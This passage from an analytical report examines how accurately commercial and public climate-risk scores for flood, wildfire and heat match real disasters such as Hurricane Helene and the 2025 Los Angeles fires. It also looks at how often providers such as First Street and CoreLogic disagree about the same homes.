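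Kaminski lists NFIP claims, federal disaster assistance claims and high-water marks as inputs to First Street's 2021 model. On its help page *How do I know if my Flood Factor score is accurate?*, the company refers to data used "to both inform and validate flood projections". As with Verisk's or KatRisk's models, a match with those claims would be weaker evidence than it looks, because claims were also an input to the model.

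First Street has also produced hindcasts. Its *Review of Hurricane Debby* (2024) appeared within days of the storm and describes the company's re-creation as accurate on both the areas flooded and the depth of water, citing close agreement with media and homeowner reports. Such reports are a poor way to find false alarms, because few people report that their house stayed dry.

### Why a FEMA map is not the right answer

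Owners who dispute a high score often point out that FEMA's map puts them outside the flood zone. The Nebraska complaint makes the same argument about South Sioux City, where First Street rates 1,461 properties as having "major" or higher flood risk and FEMA puts 91 in its high-risk zone. These disagreements don't show which source is wrong.

FEMA's map omits most rainfall flooding and most of the country's rivers and streams. Bates and colleagues report that the programme had covered only a third of those rivers and streams by 2020, at a cost of $10.6 billion. According to National Geographic's *Many Americans are buying homes in flood zones*, mapmakers concentrated on coasts and major rivers because those had the best gauge records. Some of the maps are two decades old. FEMA's 100-year zones cover 572,000 square kilometres, compared with 1,007,000 in First Street's original model. Bates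 and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 980,450, which suggests that much of the extra area is at risk of flooding, although it doesn't confirm the risk to any particular property.

The map also reduces a continuous risk to a single line. A house just inside the boundary may have a 1.1% annual chance of flooding, while its neighbour just outside may have a 0.9% chance. Only the first owner has to buy insurance, and the second may conclude there is no danger.

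Past floods confirm that the line misses many homes:

- Wing and colleagues found that 27% of NFIP claims came from outside the high-risk zones.
- In North Carolina, 43% of the buildings that flooded between 1996 and 2020 were outside them, according to a study in the journal *Earth's Future* that *New study targets past flooding as key to helping property owners* reports.
- In Houston, more than half of 100,000 documented flood-prone buildings are outside, as the researchers Yilei Yu, Dylan Connor and James Elliott write in Fortune's *About 6 million more U.S. homes are at risk of flooding* (2026).

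First Street's figure for Hurricane Debby is higher still, at 78%, but it comes from the company's own simulation, so it isn't independent evidence that First Street is right and FEMA is wrong. National Geographic repeated the figure as a share of the properties that flooded.

Even the observed percentages are easy to misread, because almost all homes are outside the zones. At Wing and colleagues' modelled rates, a building inside a zone is about 19 times as likely to flood as one outside, but more than half of all flooded buildings would still be outside because 96% of properties are. A map can therefore identify the most dangerous places fairly well and still miss most of the homes that flood.

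### Hurricane Helene

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded many homes in the mountains of western North Carolina that FEMA's map had placed outside the high-risk zone. On one street in Swannanoa, near Asheville, 24 homes flooded to the gutters and only one family had flood insurance, according to ABC News' *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners* (2026). A Washington Post analysis found that only 2% of properties in the region's mountain counties were in FEMA's high-risk zone, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *FEMA Maps Missed Parts Of North Carolina Devastated By Hurricane Helene*. In Asheville's Buncombe County, the zone contained about 2,100 of 125,000 properties, while First Street's model put 19,500 at risk, according to the Sun Journal's version of the analysis.

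These figures count homes at risk, not homes that Helene flooded. After a disaster, a model that rates more homes as at risk looks better, even if it rates too many that way. Judging First Street's map would require checking how many of the 19,500 at-risk homes flooded and how many of the other 105,500 did. The Nebraska complaint cites one home in Asheville that had a flood score of 10 and stayed dry through Helene. First Street told the owners that it had reduced confidence in its results for that area.

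FEMA's map did better in some places. Bloomberg compared it with satellite-based estimates of Helene's flooding in four southern cities. Most of the flooding detected in Tampa was inside the map's high-risk zone, according to Insurance Journal's *Hurricanes Milton and Helene Expose Limits of US Flood Maps* (2024). The satellite company, Floodbase, did not supply data for Asheville because its method can underestimate flash floods in steep terrain.

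Insurance claims are little help inland either. *Flooding from Hurricane Helene and associated impacts* estimates that about 14% of buildings in the eastern third of North Carolina had flood insurance, and that the inland rate was less than a tenth of that. A model could therefore match the NFIP's claims closely by predicting coastal flooding accurately, and still be badly wrong about flooding from rain and small streams in the mountains.

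## Do wildfire and heat scores match what has happened?

Data on wildfire claims is harder to get than data on flood claims because private insurers cover fire damage and keep their own records. Researchers instead use maps of past fires and, in California, inspection reports from the state fire agency, Cal Fire, on buildings in a fire's path. They can use the maps to check whether fires burned where a model predicted, and the reports to check whether the houses it rated most vulnerable were the ones that burned down.

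Independent researchers have mostly tested public models. Most of the evidence about the scores that insurers and home buyers see comes from newspapers and the companies that sell them.

### Burn probabilities and later fires

The US Forest Service uses a simulation program called FSim to map burn probability, the chance that a patch of land will burn in a given year. In *Evaluating a simulation-based wildfire burn probability map for the conterminous US*, Carlson compared the map released in 2020 with 3,112 large fires from 2016 to 2022. The Forest Service had calibrated the map on fires up to 2015, so the comparison tested it on fires that were not used in the calibration.

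Carlson split the burnable land in each of 128 regions into fifths by the map's burn probability. On average, about 40% of the burned area fell in the highest fifth, more than the 20% expected if fires burned at random but less than the 53% the map's probabilities implied. The map therefore ranks land usefully but exaggerates the contrast between dangerous and safer places.

The map did worst on the largest fires, which matter most. In the western regions that had fires of every size, about three-quarters of the area burned by ordinary fires was in the two highest of the map's five burn-probability groups. For the largest 1% of fires, less than half was. In many parts of southern California, the burned area was spread almost evenly across the five groups. The map had predicted only small differences there because burn probability is high nearly everywhere, so it was unhelpful for choosing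 between hillsides rather than wrong.

A newer edition, with more recent vegetation and weather data, did much better on the western fires of 2021 and 2022. Of the area that burned, 48% fell in its highest fifth, compared with 29% for the older edition. The age of a wildfire map clearly matters, although two years of fires are not many and Carlson could not tell whether the vegetation or the weather data made the difference.

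Moran and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in California, comparing yearly FSim maps for 2020–2023 with the fires that followed. CarbonPlan's *Basic burn probability benchmarking* adapts their method and describes its results as comparable to theirs, with higher burn probabilities on land that burned than on land that didn't.

None of this is direct evidence about houses in towns, because FSim treats developed land as unable to burn and Carlson left that land out of the comparison.

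### An open model of 156 million buildings

CarbonPlan's Open Climate Risk, released in February 2026, extends FSim's burn probabilities into towns and publishes a risk estimate for each of about 156 million buildings in the lower 48 states. CarbonPlan's *Methods* gives the formula:

**Annual risk of loss = burn probability × expected damage if the site burns**

The expected damage comes from a Forest Service project and depends on flame length and vegetation. It ranges from 10% of a building's value, for short flames in grass, to 100%, for flames longer than 12 feet among trees. If half the simulated fires at a site would destroy 40% of a building's value and the other half 80%, the expected damage is 60%. If the site also has a 0.5% chance of burning each year, the annual risk of loss is 0.3%. The calculation assumes a generic building, so a concrete house and a wooden house on the same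 spot get the same figure.

The team extended burn probability from vegetation into towns using the wind direction during the most fire-prone 1% of hours from 1979 to 2022. A neighbourhood downwind of burnable hills in those hours gets a higher probability than one upwind. The probability extends at most about 1.5 kilometres from the vegetation.

The result of the team's check against past fires, described earlier, also held up when the check covered only developed land. This gives some support for spreading the probability by wind, but the test is fairly easy to pass, because the parts of a town nearest the hills burn most often and almost any method would give them higher probabilities. Another weakness is that the model uses vegetation from 2020, while the fire records go back more than 70 years. Carlson chose not to test the newer Forest Service map on fires from before 2020 because those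 fires had already changed the vegetation that the map records.

Chegwidden and colleagues also compared their estimates with two public datasets. They calculated the correlation with the Forest Service project's own risk estimates across the buildings in each census tract, and the average was 0.79. More than a third of the variation is therefore unshared, even though both datasets use the same expected-damage layer and related burn probabilities.

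Agreement about California was much weaker. The team used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two datasets rank the same buildings:

| Datasets compared, California only | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Open Climate Risk and Cal Fire's hazard zones | 0.19 |
| Forest Service project and Cal Fire's hazard zones | 0.15 |
| Forest Service project and Open Climate Risk | 0.21 |

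If no buildings tie, a tau of 0.2 means that two datasets agree on which building is in more danger for 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 60% is only a rough guide here because Cal Fire's map has few categories, which makes ties common. The two related datasets agree much less here than in the national comparison, partly because this test covers only burn probability and leaves out the damage layer they share. The comparison can't show which of the three datasets is most accurate.

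### The Los Angeles fires of January 2025

The Eaton and Palisades fires both started on 7 January 2025. Eaton, best known for the damage it did in the suburb of Altadena, destroyed 9,414 structures, and Palisades destroyed 6,837, according to LA County's *Key Facts About the Eaton and Palisades Fires*. Every provider had already rated the homes in the fires' path, so those ratings can be tested against the damage.

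Cal Fire's hazard map performed well in the Palisades Fire but badly in the Eaton Fire. A Los Angeles Times analysis, reprinted in Firehouse as *Fire Hazard Maps Changing after Altadena, CA, Inferno*, found that 83% of the structures destroyed in the Eaton Fire were outside the map's "very high" hazard zones, compared with 0.1% in the Palisades Fire. Before these fires, David Sapsis, who leads the agency's mapping, had calculated that about 95% of home losses in past fires occurred inside such zones. Most of the exceptions came from the Tubbs Fire, which burned into Santa Rosa in 2017.

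The private ratings of Altadena were mostly higher, though the published figures count different things:

| Rating | Share rated as dangerous | Share of what | Who did the counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal Fire, "very high" zone | 17% | Structures the Eaton Fire destroyed | Los Angeles Times, in Firehouse |
| First Street, "severe" or "extreme" | 94% | Altadena properties inside the fire's perimeter | Los Angeles Times, in Firehouse |
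| ZestyAI's Z-FIRE, "high" or "very high" | 87% | Area the Eaton Fire affected | ZestyAI |
| Cotality wildfire hazard, above "moderate" | About 25% | Structures inside the fire's perimeter | Cotality, in Insurance Journal |

First Street's result is the best evidence supporting a private wildfire score, because reporters did the counting and the company had published its scores before the fire. Bloomberg reached a similar figure. *Fire Danger in LA Is All Around* (Tartar, 2025) reports that about 95% of the homes destroyed in Altadena had a First Street fire score of at least 7.

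As with the maps of Hurricane Helene, though, these percentages are weak evidence without a count of homes in similar foothill suburbs that scored 7 or more and didn't burn. Altadena's owners also couldn't have learned much about their own houses from the score, because the share of homes with high scores was about the same among those that burned down as in the whole burned area.

We can't confirm First Street's probabilities from this fire either. The company's "severe" rating means at least a 1 in 7 chance of being in a wildfire over 30 years, or about 0.5% a year. One fire is consistent with a chance several times higher or lower than that.

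Cotality's figures are the hardest to interpret. In February 2025 Tartar reported that the company, then called CoreLogic, had rated the vast majority of Altadena's homes "high" or "very high" risk. Six months later, the company's analysis rated 75% of the structures inside the Eaton perimeter as low to moderate wildfire hazard. Both can be true because they seem to concern different products. CoreLogic calculated the scores it gave Bloomberg from the expected cost of repairs, while the hazard rating covers conditions around the property, such as vegetation, wind and drought.

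According to the August analysis, the homes with low to moderate wildfire hazard had a high or very high conflagration hazard, a separate rating for fire that spreads between buildings. But a company that sells several ratings can usually find one that fits a disaster afterwards, so it is more useful for an insurer to ask which rating it was relying on before the fire.

### When houses become the fuel

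Both fires began in vegetation and then spread from building to building in strong, dry winds, according to *2025 LA County Wildfires Early Insights* (2025) from IBHS, the insurance industry's research institute. Once a few houses are burning, their heat and embers can keep the fire spreading without brush. Some houses in the two fires stood less than 10 feet apart. Chegwidden and colleagues note that at that distance, one burning house is almost certain to ignite others.

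Most models have no way to represent this. Cal Fire's model calculates the hazard in wild vegetation, then estimates how far flames and embers could reach into a town from there. For the 2025 edition of its map, the agency updated the weather data and ember estimates but left the method otherwise largely unchanged, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Open Climate Risk has the same limitation. Its burn probability extends only about 1.5 kilometres into town, however hard the wind blows.

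First Street's model goes farther by letting simulated fires cross built-up land. Jeremy Porter, the company's head of climate implications, told the Los Angeles Times that houses in the model can burn and spread fire to one another. In the company's 2022 paper, however, built-up land burned as vegetation and houses were not fuel. Either the company has changed the model since or Porter was simplifying. The difference matters because closely packed wooden houses don't burn the way brush does.

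A proper simulation of fire spreading between buildings would need data on the spacing, walls, roof and vents of every building, because a house's chance of burning depends on what its neighbours are made of. CarbonPlan knows of only one model that works this way. The model's developers have used it to recreate past fires, rather than forecast new ones, in a handful of communities where such data existed.

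Cotality's figures for the Palisades Fire suggest that a hazard rating based on vegetation can be badly misleading once fire is spreading among houses. Properties with a low to moderate wildfire hazard but a high conflagration hazard made up 37% of those inside the perimeter and 48% of those destroyed, so they were about 1.6 times as likely to be destroyed as the other properties there.

### How well can a learned model pick out the houses that burn?

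Several academic teams have trained models on Cal Fire's inspection reports to predict which houses burn down once a fire has arrived, which is a narrower task than most scores are built for. Their methods are public, and their results give some idea of how well a proprietary model trained on similar data could perform.

In *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) studied 9,883 homes in and around the Palisades Fire, of which 56% burned down. They trained a gradient-boosted model, the same general type as Z-FIRE, on terrain, vegetation, moisture and the layout of buildings. When they assigned homes at random to training and test sets, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.92. When they kept all the homes in each one-kilometre square together, so that a test home's close neighbours were rarely in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.75.

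The drop shows how much data leakage had inflated the first result. Even 0.75 may be optimistic for a new fire, because every home in the study faced the same winds on the same days. A much simpler logistic regression did equally well in the stricter test, and its probabilities were better calibrated.

The strongest predictor of destruction was the number of buildings within 100 metres. The odds of destruction quadrupled with each standard deviation increase in that number, and climbed especially steeply above about 50 or 60 buildings. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend using their model to screen neighbourhoods, but not to predict whether individual properties will be destroyed.

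They also left out inspectors' records of roof, eave and vent types, which are made after the fire, when there may be little left to look at. Inspectors listed the eaves as "unknown" for 69% of destroyed structures and 0.3% of undamaged ones. A model trained on these records would learn that a house with unknown eaves has usually burned down, which doesn't help forecast which houses will burn.

Bar, Li and Banerjee (2026) found a similar drop in a larger study, *Explaining building damage from wildfires in California*, which used more than 100,000 inspections from 22 fires. Their full model was right about 88% of the time in a test that kept training and test buildings at least 200 metres apart. When they held out whole squares of a grid covering the state, accuracy fell to 68% and varied widely from square to square. Because 54% of the buildings had burned down, a model that always predicted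 destruction would have been right more than half the time.

The full model also used the weather on the day of the fire, which no seller of scores knows in advance. Without weather or the team's rating of each building's flammability, the model was 62% accurate in the stricter test.

Better photographs have not yet solved the problem. *Wildfire-SSR* (Ho, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combined satellite images with street-level photographs of about 37,000 structures affected by the Eaton and Palisades fires. An AI model read details such as siding and roof material from the photographs. The system sorted buildings into five levels of risk with an F1 score of about 0.25, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. The researchers scored it pixel by pixel, so some of the errors come from misplacing a building's outline rather than misjudging its risk, but the result is still far from a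 reliable rating for one house.

### The sellers' own figures

ZestyAI publishes more test results than most sellers of wildfire scores. For the Los Angeles fires, it compared Z-FIRE's ratings with the area burned and the structures destroyed. ZestyAI reports that its neighbourhood score had rated over 91% of the affected area as high or very high risk, and none as very low. It is harder to distinguish between structures inside the same fires, and there the structures with the highest property scores were 50% more likely to be destroyed than those with the lowest.

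That is a modest difference. ZestyAI puts overall destruction at 60%, so perhaps about 72% of the houses with the highest risk scores burned down, compared with 48% of those with the lowest. The company doesn't say how many houses were in each group, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

ZestyAI's *Wildfire Risk in 2026* (2026) scored every residential property in the country and found that those in the highest risk tier were about 500 times as likely as those in the lowest to fall inside a fire perimeter in 2025. But the lowest tier contains 91% of US properties, including many in places where wildfires rarely reach homes. California had 92% of the properties inside that year's perimeters, and the two Los Angeles fires caused nearly 90% of the country's structural losses. That ratio therefore depends heavily on how the model had rated a few neighbourhoods that burned in the same windstorm,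 and it does not measure calibration.

The same publication describes three smaller fires:

| Fire in 2025 | Rated high or very high inside the perimeter | Rated high or very high statewide |
|---|---|---|
| Flat Fire, Oregon | 95% | About 8% |
| Monroe Canyon Fire, Utah | 100% | 9% |
| Black Cove Fire, North Carolina | 84% | 5% |

These are better tests, because the company says it had assigned the ratings before the fires, and North Carolina is well outside the region that most wildfire models are trained on. They support the claim that Z-FIRE can pick out the fire-prone parts of a state. However, the statewide average is an easy benchmark because it includes city centres. A free vegetation map might have picked out similar places, and ZestyAI doesn't report how one would have done. The company also chose which three fires to present, and the Oregon result is based on 107 properties.

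In Los Angeles, ZestyAI counts more than 3,000 properties in the affected areas that it had rated as risky and federal assessments had rated low. To show which source was better, it would also have to count the properties that it had rated low and federal assessments had rated as risky, and then see which properties in each group burned.

No one outside ZestyAI appears to have reproduced any of these results. That would require each property's score from before the fire, including properties that didn't burn, but ZestyAI's reports contain only percentages. The company offers to test Z-FIRE on an insurer's own policies, which could be a stronger check, but the insurer doesn't have to publish the results. Several state regulators have approved the model for use in pricing, but approval doesn't mean they reproduced its accuracy figures.

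The number of separate fires, more than the number of burned buildings, limits what any of these models can learn. Cotality counts at least 10 major wildfires in five years that became conflagrations and destroyed more than 26,000 structures in total, according to Insurance Journal. Well over half of those structures were in Los Angeles.

### Heat

A heat score is much easier to check, at least in part. First Street's depends on average high temperatures at the property now and in 30 years. Weather stations across the country record the high every day, whereas the house by the creek might flood only once in a century. If a model overestimates a place's current highs by three degrees, a few summers of readings will show it.

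The test is fair only if the provider kept those stations out of the data used to build the model. Even then, it checks the model only at the stations, many of which are at airports or on open ground, so it doesn't measure how well the model captures differences between gardens. An auditor can check this by putting a shaded thermometer in the garden for a summer and comparing its readings with those from the nearest station.

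Suppose the station's long-term average July high is 94°F and the model gives 97°F for the garden. July turns out hot, averaging 96°F at the station and 98°F in the garden. The garden is about two degrees hotter than the station, so its long-term average should be near 96°F. The model is about a degree too high, but this makes no difference here because 96°F and 97°F fall in the same band of First Street's scale. Comparing the two sites over the same days removes most of the effect of an unusual summer.

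The 30-year projection has the same problem as a 30-year flood forecast. Providers also use different measures of heat, so a good result for average highs would not validate a count of dangerously humid days.

The larger problem is that a heat score can predict temperature accurately without predicting harm, which is hard to measure for individual homes. A flood leaves a repair bill and often an insurance claim, but heat mostly affects the people inside, and home insurers don't receive claims for bad sleep or higher electricity bills. Hospital records and death certificates describe patients rather than their homes, and a doctor may record a heart attack without mentioning the heat that brought it on. The harm also depends on whether the air conditioning works, whether the household can afford to run it, and how old and healthy the occupants are, so two identical neighboring houses can have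 the same accurate heat score while one is comfortable and the other is dangerous.

Researchers can link heat to deaths or hospital visits across a whole city, where differences between households average out. No comparable record exists for individual homes. A provider could therefore use independent measurements to show that its temperatures are right, but it would have little evidence that heat harms the occupants of a home scoring 9 more than those of a home scoring 5.

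## How often do providers disagree about the same home?

Few homes flood or burn often enough to show which provider is right about them, but anyone with two providers' data can compare their estimates for every home. The largest such comparison covers about 83 million single-family houses, nearly all of those in the lower 48 states. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues at the Philadelphia Fed calculated the absolute difference between CoreLogic's and First Street's estimates of each house's average annual loss (AAL) from flood, hurricane wind and wildfire.

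| Peril | CoreLogic's average AAL | First Street's average AAL | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | $130 | $149 | $222 |
| Hurricane wind | $98 | $128 | $88 |
| Wildfire | $27 | $28 | $38 |
| All three | $256 | $308 | $322 |

The providers nearly agree about the average house, but their average gap is larger than either provider's average estimate.

The median gap between the two providers' estimates of a house's annual loss is only $23, because both expect almost no loss at most houses. But the gap is at least $1,184 for one house in 20, and at least $5,604 for one in 100. For a house in that last group, two insurers using different providers could charge premiums that differ by thousands of dollars a year.

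### Same average, different homes

Suppose two providers each rate the same 1,000 houses. Each gives 50 of them an AAL of $5,000 and the rest zero, so both providers' averages are $250. If they pick the same 50 houses, the average gap between their estimates for each house is zero. If they pick entirely different ones, 100 houses have a gap of $5,000 and the average gap is $500, twice the average estimate. If they pick 25 of the same houses, the average gap is $250, the same as the average estimate.

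The real estimates are close to that last case. The published averages imply that the two providers place about 43% of their expected losses on the same houses. The share is 61% for hurricane wind, 31% for wildfire and 20% for flood.

An insurer with policies spread evenly across the country could therefore plan for roughly the same losses using either provider's total, but its choice of provider would greatly change which customers it charged for those losses.

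### Do they agree about neighbourhoods?

Errors in the estimates for individual houses might cancel out over a larger area. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues tested this by averaging the estimates within each census tract (roughly a neighbourhood) and each county, then calculating the correlation between providers. The correlation is 1 if two providers' estimates rise exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

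| Peril | Houses | Census tracts | Counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Wildfire | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Hurricane wind | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Providers agree more on county averages than on individual homes, but they still differ considerably. The correlation between two providers' county averages for flood is 0.53, so one provider's averages account for only 28% of the variation in the other's. Condon's view that projections may be useful for a whole municipality seems a little optimistic for flood and wildfire, at least for a buyer with data from only one provider.

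The high figure for hurricane wind mostly reflects agreement about which areas are at risk. The two providers agree that hurricanes threaten the Gulf coast more than Ohio, but they hardly agree about which houses on a Gulf coast street would suffer more damage. When CoreLogic puts a house's expected wind loss $1 per $1,000 of replacement cost above its tract's average, First Street's estimate for the same house is, on average, only 5 cents above the tract's average. When CoreLogic's average for a whole tract is $1 higher, First Street's average for that tract is $1.16 higher. The within-tract figures for wildfire and flood are 13 cents and 19 cents.

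Some of the measured disagreement about individual houses may come from how the economists compared the datasets. They paired the two datasets by nearest neighbour, so they may have given a few houses the First Street estimate for the house next door. Such mismatches matter most for flood, where a few feet of elevation can change the estimate completely, and hardly affect county averages. The economists also used the midpoint of the range of flood and wind losses that First Street gives for each house, so some estimates that appear to disagree may fall within the range First Street considers plausible.

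CoreLogic models hurricane wind and wildfire only in selected areas and describes the risk elsewhere as negligible. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues counted the risk in those other areas as zero. This adds agreement between the providers where First Street's estimate is also near zero and disagreement where First Street finds a small risk, although CoreLogic made no estimate in either case.

The correlations also depend heavily on a small number of houses with very large loss estimates, so the 0.20 for flood mostly reflects disagreement about those houses. The comparison covers estimates of average annual losses, not the scores on listing sites, and two providers' scores could match better or worse than their loss estimates.

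The economists don't say which provider is better. Insurance claims could help settle that, but the broadest comparison using claims, by Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, is awaiting correction.

### Who lives where the gap is widest

Amornsiripanitch and colleagues sorted census tracts into fifths by the size of the average gap:

| | Narrowest gaps | Widest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, per $1,000 of replacement cost | $0.08 | $4.26 |
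| Median household income | $85,479 | $76,789 |
| Median home value | $380,018 | $325,466 |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree | 35.1% | 28.6% |
| Residents aged 65 or over | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| White residents | 54.9% | 64.1% |
| People per square mile | 5,203 | 2,487 |

On a house that would cost $250,000 to rebuild, those gaps come to about $21 and $1,065 a year. The tracts with the widest gaps are poorer, older, whiter and more rural. But income doesn't fall steadily as the gaps widen, since it is highest in the middle fifth of tracts, at $90,962.

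The tracts with the widest gaps are also the most dangerous according to both providers. This pattern is partly arithmetic, although the economists argue that it isn't mechanical, since providers could in principle agree closely about very risky places and disagree about safer ones. No estimate can fall below zero, so a wide gap requires at least one high estimate.

Relative to the size of the estimates, disagreement is greatest where the risk is low. In the tracts with the narrowest gaps, the average gap is 86% of the maximum possible given the two providers' averages, compared with 54% in the tracts with the widest gaps. The uncertainty in dollars is greater in dangerous places, but the providers are more likely to agree that those places are dangerous.

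### Premiums follow CoreLogic

If insurers charged extra for uncertainty, premiums would be higher wherever the two estimates were far apart, regardless of which estimate was higher. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues tested this only for wind and wildfire, using their 9.5 million home insurance policies active in June 2024. They adjusted for insurer, zip code, deductible, coverage amount, home value and the owner's credit score.

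They found no surcharge where the two providers' estimates were far apart. After they controlled for the average of the two estimates, premiums were slightly lower where the gap was wide. The reason is that premiums rise more with CoreLogic's estimates than with First Street's. When the two are included separately, an extra $1 of expected loss per $1,000 is associated with a premium about 7% higher for CoreLogic's data and about 0.8% higher for First Street's. Premiums were 1.8% higher than otherwise expected where CoreLogic's estimate was clearly above First Street's, and 1.4% lower where it was clearly below.

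The simplest explanation is that insurers price with CoreLogic's estimates and largely ignore First Street's. The regressions can't prove this, because an insurer using another company's model would produce the same pattern if that model resembled CoreLogic's. The regressions also don't show that CoreLogic is more accurate. If First Street is right about the houses it rates as much riskier than CoreLogic does, insurers are undercharging for them and will pay more in claims than they expect.

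*Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2026) found that disagreement between models raises premiums. Heitfield compared expected losses from the seven hurricane models that the state's regulators have approved for setting property insurance rates. Premiums were higher where the models' forecasts were more widely spread. Heitfield estimates that a typical homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year if the spread had been 10% smaller in 2021.

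These results may be compatible. The Philadelphia economists adjusted for zip code, which removed any surcharge that insurers apply to a whole zip code, the kind Heitfield looked for. Florida's insurers also have reason to consider all seven models, since the state accepts them for setting rates. They would have less reason to worry about a gap between CoreLogic and a company whose estimates they don't use.

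The Philadelphia study also found that, from 2015 to 2024, net migration was higher into tracts where the providers disagree more about wind and wildfire. An extra $1 of disagreement per $1,000 was associated with net migration about 3 to 4 percentage points higher, as a share of the tract's 2015 population, with the average level of risk held constant. For flood, the researchers found no clear relationship. They read the result as a sign that people ignore the uncertainty, but movers had no scores to compare for much of the period, because First Street published none before 2020 and most buyers have never seen CoreLogic's. The result does show that a growing number of people live with uncertain estimates.

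### Two flood maps of Los Angeles

National averages can't show where two flood models disagree. In *National‐Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management* (2024), Schubert, Mach and Sanders compared First Street's flood depths for Los Angeles County with those of PRIMo, a local model that members of their team had developed. They also ran PRIMo-Drain, a version that includes 153,280 street drains.

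The researchers counted land as flooded if the water was more than 30 centimetres (about a foot) deep. They then divided the area flooded in both models by the area flooded in at least one. This measure is the critical success index, on which First Street's original model scored 0.78 against FEMA's 100-year zones. In Los Angeles, it scored 0.24 against PRIMo and 0.20 against PRIMo-Drain for the 100-year flood, and 0.16 against each for the 20-year flood.

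Schubert and colleagues describe the 24% as about a 1 in 4 chance that the models agree on which properties are at risk. That is a fair summary as long as readers remember that the 24% leaves out all the properties both models consider safe, and that the team measured land, including streets, in three-metre squares.

The 24% also combines disagreement about how much land floods with disagreement about which land floods. First Street's flooded area was 1.91 times the size of PRIMo's, so the overlap could not have exceeded 52% even if First Street's area had contained all of PRIMo's. The published figures imply that First Street's area covered about 56% of PRIMo's, while PRIMo's covered only about 29% of First Street's. An owner whose home is outside First Street's flood area could take a little comfort from the comparison, but an owner whose home is inside it would have good reason to ask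 for a second opinion.

The balance varied sharply across the county:

| Test area, 100-year flood | First Street's flooded area compared with PRIMo's | Compared with PRIMo-Drain's |
|---|---|---|
| Foothills | 3.11 times | 4.72 times |
| Urban core | 1.03 times | 3.15 times |
| Beside the main river channels | 0.56 times | 0.66 times |
| Coast | 0.73 times | 0.84 times |

In the urban core, First Street and PRIMo predicted almost the same flooded area, but adding street drains to PRIMo (PRIMo-Drain) cut its flooded area by about two-thirds. For the 20-year flood, however, First Street's flooded area in the urban core was only 59% of PRIMo-Drain's. A national model may assume that city drains can handle frequent storms, whereas PRIMo-Drain tracks the rain and shows some streets flooding anyway.

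PRIMo-Drain's treatment of drains could still be wrong, because the team had no flood measurements to tune it with. They approximated the county's design standard by adjusting how easily water enters the drains until, in a 20-year storm, the water was no deeper than the kerb across at least 90% of the flooded area in a test district. They acknowledge that the drains don't necessarily meet that standard everywhere. A neighbourhood with blocked or undersized drains could flood much as First Street predicts.

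The models gave similar totals for the whole county. First Street put 495,000 people in the 100-year flood area and PRIMo put 425,000. But across the county's 85 municipalities, First Street typically differed from PRIMo by a factor of four to five, and from PRIMo-Drain by a factor of seven to nine. The largest difference, 18-fold, was in the value of property exposed to the 20-year flood. Small numbers can produce large ratios, so a city with two exposed houses on one map and 36 on the other would also have an 18-fold difference. But even a fourfold difference could decide which city gets money for a flood project.

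The models also differed on which racial groups are disproportionately exposed to flooding. On PRIMo's map of the 100-year flood, Black residents were much more exposed than their share of the population would suggest, and White residents much less. On First Street's map, White residents were slightly more exposed than their share would suggest. A county that directed its flood spending to the groups at greatest risk would choose different neighbourhoods depending on which map it used.

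Schubert and colleagues think PRIMo is probably more accurate, because it uses finer elevation data and detailed local records of levees, culverts and drains, but they write that they "can't say for sure". Chegwidden, Koerth and Freeman (2024) point out in *Climate risk companies don’t always agree* that two members of Schubert's team have a stake in a flood-risk company, Zeppelin Floods. Los Angeles is also a hard test because it is steep, dry and densely built, and Schubert's team would expect smaller differences in flatter and less urban places. Similarly, an earlier study that the team cites found that FEMA's maps and the national model that First Street adopted had an overlap of 55% for the whole country but 23% in the most densely developed areas.

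First Street replied that its model was different but no worse. Jeremy Porter told Smart Cities Dive that a third model would probably differ from both, and that the researchers had used a version several years old, although the current one was "not terribly" different. He also said First Street had compared both models with federal flood insurance and disaster assistance claims in the city of Los Angeles, and its own had matched slightly better. The article gives no figures for that comparison. Brett Sanders, one of the researchers, objected that many Californians outside flood zones buy the insurance to cover mudflows, so claims are an imperfect guide to where floods happen. A severe flood would test the models better, but Los Angeles hasn't had one for a long time.

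Bloomberg also compared the two models and found that they gave similar scores to only about one in five Los Angeles properties, according to Insurance Journal's version of the story. Carrier Management's version gives the figure as 21%. Neither version defines how close two scores had to be to count as similar. The figure is unlikely to cover every property in the county, because each model puts only about 5% of residents in the 100-year flood area. At least 90% are therefore outside both areas, and counting them as matches would put agreement above 90%. Bloomberg probably counted only properties that at least one model considered at risk, or used much finer grades of risk. Either way, the 21% is a second measurement of the disagreement that Schubert and colleagues found, so it isn't independent evidence of disagreement elsewhere.

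Tartar found that CoreLogic's and First Street's wildfire ratings broadly agreed in the areas that burned in January 2025, but differed in the western Palisades and parts of Altadena.

### Nine requests and two replies

Most outsiders can't make comparisons like these because they don't have the data. In December 2023, CarbonPlan took the role of a planner checking public buildings and asked nine companies for it. The request covered wildfire risk at 128 post offices in California and flood risk at 214 post offices and schools in New York.

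Jupiter Intelligence and XDI gave CarbonPlan their scores. First Street, Verisk, ClimateCheck and ZestyAI declined, some citing concerns about how CarbonPlan would present or evaluate the data. Carbon4 Finance and Climate X never replied, and Riskthinking.AI replied once and then stopped. First Street pointed out that anyone can look up its scores online, but its website's terms appeared to forbid copying scores for many addresses. CarbonPlan asked for permission and got no answer.

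Chegwidden and colleagues compared how the two companies ranked the addresses of the California post offices. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.25 for risk in about 1995 and 0.22 for risk in 2100. Both companies rated the wooded central Sierra Nevada as riskier than most of the state, but their rankings of individual addresses agreed only weakly.

The result that drew the most attention was that Jupiter and XDI both expected fire risk to rise by 2100 at only 12% of the 128 post offices. Jupiter expected a rise at 30% of them and XDI at 33%, so the overlap could not have exceeded 30%. The 12% also excludes the 49% of post offices where neither company expected a rise. Including those, the two gave the same answer for 61%.

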